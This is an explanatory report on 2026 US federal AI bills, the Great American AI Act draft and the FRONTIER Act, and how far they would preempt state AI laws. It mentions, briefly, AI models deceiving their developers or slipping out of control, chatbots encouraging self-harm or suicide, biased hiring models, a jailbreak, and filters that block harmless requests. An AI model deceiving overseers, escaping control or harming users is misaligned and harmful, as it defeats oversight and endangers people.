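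Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were only a minimum, but if it overrode stricter state rules, companies would have 15 days in New York too. Now suppose the same law also stops states from regulating how companies train AI models. A state could no longer make the vendor of the hiring tool described earlier check its training data for bias, even though Congress had written no rule about bias to replace the state's.

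Federal catastrophic-risk rules and broad preemption of state AI laws were combined in a bargain because each had different supporters. Republicans who had backed the 2025 moratorium wanted to free companies from state AI laws, but the Senate had rejected the moratorium, which offered no federal rules in return. Many Democrats wanted federal duties for frontier developers but could not pass them without Republican votes. Bullock reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually did, and wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had moved her to act.

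### What the June draft required and what it forbade

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Its main duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes them, resemble those in the state frontier laws. They include publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents by California's deadlines. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft went further than the states on audits. A large developer would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" within a year and every six months after that. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its own protocols, but these organizations would also judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the system with $100 million a year, up from $15 million. State attorneys general could request the confidential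 reports and enforce the federal rules themselves.

Little in the draft dealt with narrower harms. Employers would have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate the share of the job losses due to AI, which is more than Connecticut requires. Other parts covered AI education, research and cybersecurity. The draft placed no duties on companies over biased decisions or chatbots that harm children.

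In exchange, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Only a handful of companies would have to publish safety frameworks, but the word "any" would extend the protection from state laws to every developer, including one whose small model only ranked job applications.

The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it. This included choosing training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happened after deployment, such as how companies offered or used an AI product. They could also keep laws that apply generally, such as those on civil rights and privacy, and people could still bring product liability claims.

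*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, divided the affected state laws into two groups. The draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois by putting similar duties into federal law. It would "preempt" others, including California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI services to mark the images, audio and video they generate.

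State laws in both groups would stop applying, but only those in the first would have a close federal replacement. Watermarking would become a voluntary standard. Frontier developers would publish information about their models, but smaller developers would no longer have to summarize their training data. California's watermarking and training-data laws are not about catastrophic risk, so even by the sponsors' own account, the bar on state laws would cover more than the federal duties.

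### How a court might read "specifically regulating"

Bullock, who studies severe risks from advanced AI, considers the draft's safety provisions the best anyone had proposed in Congress. But he concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good, because courts would probably read it as overriding many more state laws than the sponsors had listed.

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to compare it with similar wording. Some federal statutes override any state law "relating to" a subject, which can include laws that merely affect it. The federal law on commercial email instead overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate such email, so a judge can look at the text of the state law. Bullock places the draft's phrase between the two. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, so that a legislature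 could not avoid preemption through careful wording.

Bullock's main example is the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law stops states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California had required slaughterhouses to euthanize pigs that could not walk rather than process them for meat, and had banned the sale of meat from such pigs. (Bullock describes the animals as inhumanely raised, but the law covered pigs that could not walk, however they were raised.) California defended the ban as a rule about sales. The Court disagreed because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way.

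A state rule on selling AI could fail for the same reason. A ban on selling hiring software trained on unrepresentative data, for example, would mention only sales, but a developer would have to train its model differently to comply.

The comparison has limits. The meat law's preemption clause is broader than the draft's, as Bullock acknowledges. The Court also distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, because those bans keep horses out of slaughterhouses altogether rather than regulating how they are handled there. By that reasoning, a state might be free to ban AI companions for children but not to require developers to train safer ones, which could push states toward the harsher rule.

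Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override several laws that the sponsors' list left out, including Colorado's SB 26-189, some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions, and a Texas law that bans companies from developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He may overstate the effect on Colorado's law, because most of it governs what an employer or lender does when making a decision. A court could strike down the law's duties on developers and keep the rest.

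Other commentators thought the phrase covered only the state frontier laws and similar future ones. Bullock suggested that if the sponsors meant this, they could say so in an amendment, and much of the opposition would disappear.

### A children's chatbot law under the draft

Bullock could not say whether the draft would override state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These laws formally regulate deployment, because they apply to the company that operates a chatbot, but some of their requirements may be impossible to meet without retraining the model. His test is whether a law either functions mainly to regulate development or leaves companies no realistic way to comply except by changing how they develop a model.

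The table applies that test to four duties like those in Connecticut's SB 5, and to a fifth that SB 5 lacks.

| Duty | How a company could comply | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Remind users that they are talking to a machine | Display a notice in the app | State keeps the rule |
| Refer suicidal users to help | Run a separate filter on messages | State probably keeps the rule |
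| Stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm | Filters, written instructions or retraining | Uncertain |
| Stop it from acting hurt when a child leaves | Written instructions or retraining | Uncertain |
| Test the model for danger to children before release | Test it before deployment | Federal law probably overrides the rule |

A state rule imposing either of the two uncertain duties would probably stand if filters and instructions worked well enough for the company to comply without changing the model. If only retraining worked, the federal law might well override the rule. States would therefore be most likely to lose their power over the behavior that is hardest to stop without retraining. A company that wanted to escape the rule would also have to persuade a judge that its own filters did not work, which could hurt its defense if parents were suing it at the same time.

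Retraining after release would cause another difficulty. The draft defined development as happening before deployment, but companies keep updating chatbots that millions of people already use. A state could argue that these updates come after deployment. The company could reply that each updated version is a new model, which it develops before releasing.

Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, who supported the draft, said it would preserve "the ability of states and parents to protect children", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The Future of Privacy Forum thought a state could more easily defend a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public, but that the line would be harder to draw if the law required changes to training or testing. A judge might give some weight to Houchin's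 remark but would start with the statute's wording, which had no exception for children.

### Whether companies can fix bias and danger after development

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objected to the line between development and deployment. In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, ARI argues that only the developer can fix a biased or dangerous model, because the developer controls the training data, the fine-tuning and the model's weights. A deployer usually gets access to the finished model through an app or a programming interface and can change none of these. ARI concludes that a state that may regulate only deployment can't require a real fix.

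ARI also argues that the records of how developers trained a model may be the best evidence of what went wrong, because developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. In most discriminatory systems the discrimination is unintended, and ARI argues that victims often can't prove it without seeing those records.

Experiments on hiring show that ARI overstates both points. Keita and colleagues found bias in fewer models when they changed the instructions, and a vendor can change instructions without access to the weights. Gao and colleagues found bias without using training records. A state could require vendors and employers to run similar tests on finished products and to stop using any that failed.

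But instructions didn't remove the bias from every model, and filters can block harmless requests, as Anthropic's did after the Fable 5 jailbreak. ARI therefore doesn't need to show that only developers can fix a problem. If retraining is the most reliable remedy, a state that can't require it must settle for a less reliable one or ban the product. ARI says states could ban employers from using AI altogether, but calls this blunt and unlikely.

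Some companies would also fall on both sides of the line. The vendor of the hiring tool might fine-tune a laboratory's model on its customers' past hiring decisions. The draft would count that as development, so a state couldn't regulate how the vendor did it, including which past decisions it chose. That choice may be the source of the tool's bias, as it was with Amazon's hiring algorithm. The state could still regulate the vendor once the tool was on sale.

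### The case for one national standard

In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion article, Obernolte and Trahan argue that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough", they write. They argue that a single standard would protect people whose states had passed nothing, and that companies would know what to build.

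Some of this protection already reaches people in other states. When California makes a developer publish a safety framework, people in Ohio can read it too, and a developer that improves a model's safeguards for California will usually offer the same model elsewhere. However, Ohio's attorney general can't enforce California's law, while the draft would allow them to enforce the federal one.

Bullock argues more persuasively that the federal government can do things no state can. It has far more money and expertise, and it handles national security. Federal agencies also have decades of practice in writing detailed rules. Under SB 53, xAI can comply with a framework that Bullock calls "barebones", because California has no power to set a minimum standard of quality. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set one.

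He also expects Illinois's audits to weaken over time, because companies will prefer whichever auditor causes them the least trouble. The experiment in Gujarat supports this concern. Federal officials could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licenses, but the draft did not make clear what would happen to a developer whose auditor found its safeguards inadequate. The officials also might not try hard. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown little interest in AI safety.

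These are good reasons to have a federal law on catastrophic risk, and they may justify barring states from setting stricter rules on it, but they don't justify overriding state laws on subjects the federal law doesn't cover. For example, federal expertise in biosecurity doesn't help an applicant rejected by a biased model if no federal rule covers her case.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who drafted a model federal statute, argues that a growing patchwork of state rules on how developers design, train and test models holds back innovation and divides safety work, and that startups and open-source developers suffer most. He would let states regulate uses of AI. His concern supports overriding state training rules on bias as much as those on weapons, since a developer can't easily train one model for Colorado and another for Texas. But the size of the problem depends on how many conflicting training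 rules states pass. By mid-2026 the three frontier laws were nearly identical, and most of the other state laws concerned particular uses.

Critics on the other side had reason to think the draft's bar on state laws too narrow. Most companies that use AI don't develop models, so an employer with offices in Connecticut and Colorado would still have to give applicants different notices in each state. Companion chatbot companies would still face a different law in each state, except for any duties that courts treated as regulating development. The draft offered these businesses little of the relief expected from the 2025 moratorium. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, labor and civil society groups all opposed the draft. The industry opposition makes it harder to accept the charge in Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan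 Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that "Big Tech is celebrating" the proposal.

Extending the bar on state laws to cover deployment would have met this complaint, but it would also have removed most state protection against everyday harms. The draft's sponsors would then have needed federal rules on hiring, lending and chatbots to replace that protection, and would have had to settle the disputes that a narrow law was meant to avoid.

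### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan changed course in seven weeks. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains only the frontier part of their framework and lists the subjects it takes from the states. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, no state may impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning:

- disclosure of how they manage and test for catastrophic risk;
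- outside audits of that work;
- reports of safety incidents to government.

The bill expressly lets states protect minors from harms caused by the use of AI, including through rules on self-harm, sexual content and age checks. States can also regulate what deployers and users do, enforce general laws, and decide how their own agencies use AI.

The table compares the two versions. The entries for the state laws give the most likely reading, and those for the June draft follow Bullock where he and the sponsors differ.

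| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that companies must address | Catastrophic risk; notice of layoffs linked to AI | Catastrophic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Overrides | Overrides most of their duties |
| California's training data summaries | Overrides | Keeps |
| Texas ban on developing AI for child abuse material | Overrides | Keeps |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Overrides at least the developers' duties | Keeps |
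| Chatbot laws that protect children | Uncertain | Keeps |
| Connecticut's notice to job applicants | Keeps | Keeps |
| General discrimination law | Keeps | Keeps |
| When the bar on state laws ends | After three years | No end date |

The sponsors also reduced the federal duties. The June version would have required every large frontier developer to have a licensed organization judge its safeguards. The July version would require this only of "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Other large developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois.

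The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Officials could not use any other law to restrict a model because of such a risk, so the bill would replace the kind of improvised order that took Fable 5 offline in June.

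The narrower bar on state rules won over some critics. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer group focused on technology, now supported the bill, and said the bar covered only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addressed. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, had worried about the June draft, but in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Purser called the later version the strongest AI safety proposal so far. ARI was less satisfied and titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

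The text doesn't quite match the sponsors' description. Its clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure, and doesn't require the incident to be catastrophic. A state might therefore be unable to make a developer report that its chatbot had encouraged several adults to kill themselves. The exception for minors would not apply, and the federal duty to report covers only thefts of model weights, loss of control, serious deception of the developer and actual catastrophes. A court might read the clause more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI", but as written it could also block a state rule requiring developers to report flaws that cause many small harms.

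The FRONTIER Act's bar on state rules also covers more companies than its duties do. Suppose a laboratory trains a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. California's SB 53 classes it as a large developer and requires it to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act does not require one, because the laboratory is $100 million short of the spending threshold. Yet the bar protects anyone who builds an AI model, so California could no longer require the framework.

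Timing is also a problem, because large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, while the section on state laws has no delayed start. California might therefore lose its power to enforce SB 53 up to a year before the federal duty replaced it. The state could answer that SB 53's obligations are not "new", since they existed before the federal law. If a court agreed, all three state frontier laws might survive, and companies would not get the single standard the sponsors had promised.

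Congress could correct all of these mismatches and still keep a national standard. For example, the bill could override a state duty only for a company that already has a federal duty on the same subject. Bullock called a trade of this kind, in which equivalent federal rules on catastrophic risk would replace state ones, a very reasonable compromise.

### The Senate talks and the coalition letter

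Senate negotiations involving Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar considered stronger duties, including a duty of care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under that duty, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also let the government stop the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

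A duty of care would demand more of a company than publishing a framework and following it. It would also make it more important that the duty and the federal bar on state laws cover the same harms. If the duty covered only catastrophic harm but the bar covered all state AI laws, companies would face much tougher rules on rare disasters but would be free of most AI-specific rules on everyday harms.

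On September 16, after the summer's incidents, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders in a letter that ARI (2026) posted. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that lets states go further. They wrote that Congress should not remove strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

The letter has an unusual mix of signatories, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which worry mainly about extinction, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. It presents catastrophic and possibly existential risk as the reason to act, and mentions safety rules for children's chatbots only as one of several other measures that deserve attention. Groups that work on narrower harms could accept a federal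 law about catastrophe because the federal floor would let them keep pursuing their own concerns in the states. Public Knowledge also signed the letter, even though it supported the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from going further on most matters of catastrophic risk.

By then, senators disagreed about how far the bill should go, as Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In late September, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that any committee vote would have to wait until the short session after the election.

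### Floors and ceilings after the talks stalled

In October, when the House draft on lawsuits appeared, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic risks. Together, the two plans would have Congress address catastrophes and everyday harms in separate measures. In November, House plans took the approach the coalition had asked for and would keep stronger state laws in force.

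A floor removes the danger that a narrow federal law will leave other harms without any rules. It also lets states correct federal mistakes. For instance, if Congress set its computing threshold too high, a state could regulate a dangerous model below it. Bullock's biggest worry about the June draft was that it would block such laws in the future, because states had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI rules and the risks were likely to grow.

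But a floor takes away what Republicans and many companies wanted from the bargain, because a developer would have to follow the federal rules and then check whether New York or Illinois demanded more. If Democrats offer only a floor, they need votes from lawmakers who care about catastrophic risk for its own sake.

A federal law that overrides state rules only on catastrophic risk would do less harm than one that overrides them on all AI development. Weapons and loss of control threaten people in every state, and companies can't easily follow different state instructions for testing the same model. Variation between states is more useful for everyday harms. Colorado requires an explanation after a rejection and Connecticut requires a notice beforehand, so researchers may eventually compare the two. A national ban on such laws would end the comparison before either state's rules for employers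 had taken effect.

The three-year limit in the June draft partly answered these concerns. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it would force Congress to revisit the subject as the technology changed. If the federal duties continued after the bar on state laws expired, states could add stricter rules of their own. The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws, but permanently unless Congress acted again, and Bullock had warned that even a good framework from 2026 might not be enough for later models.

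By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, so SB 53 remained in force and companies were preparing for the other state laws due to take effect on January 1.
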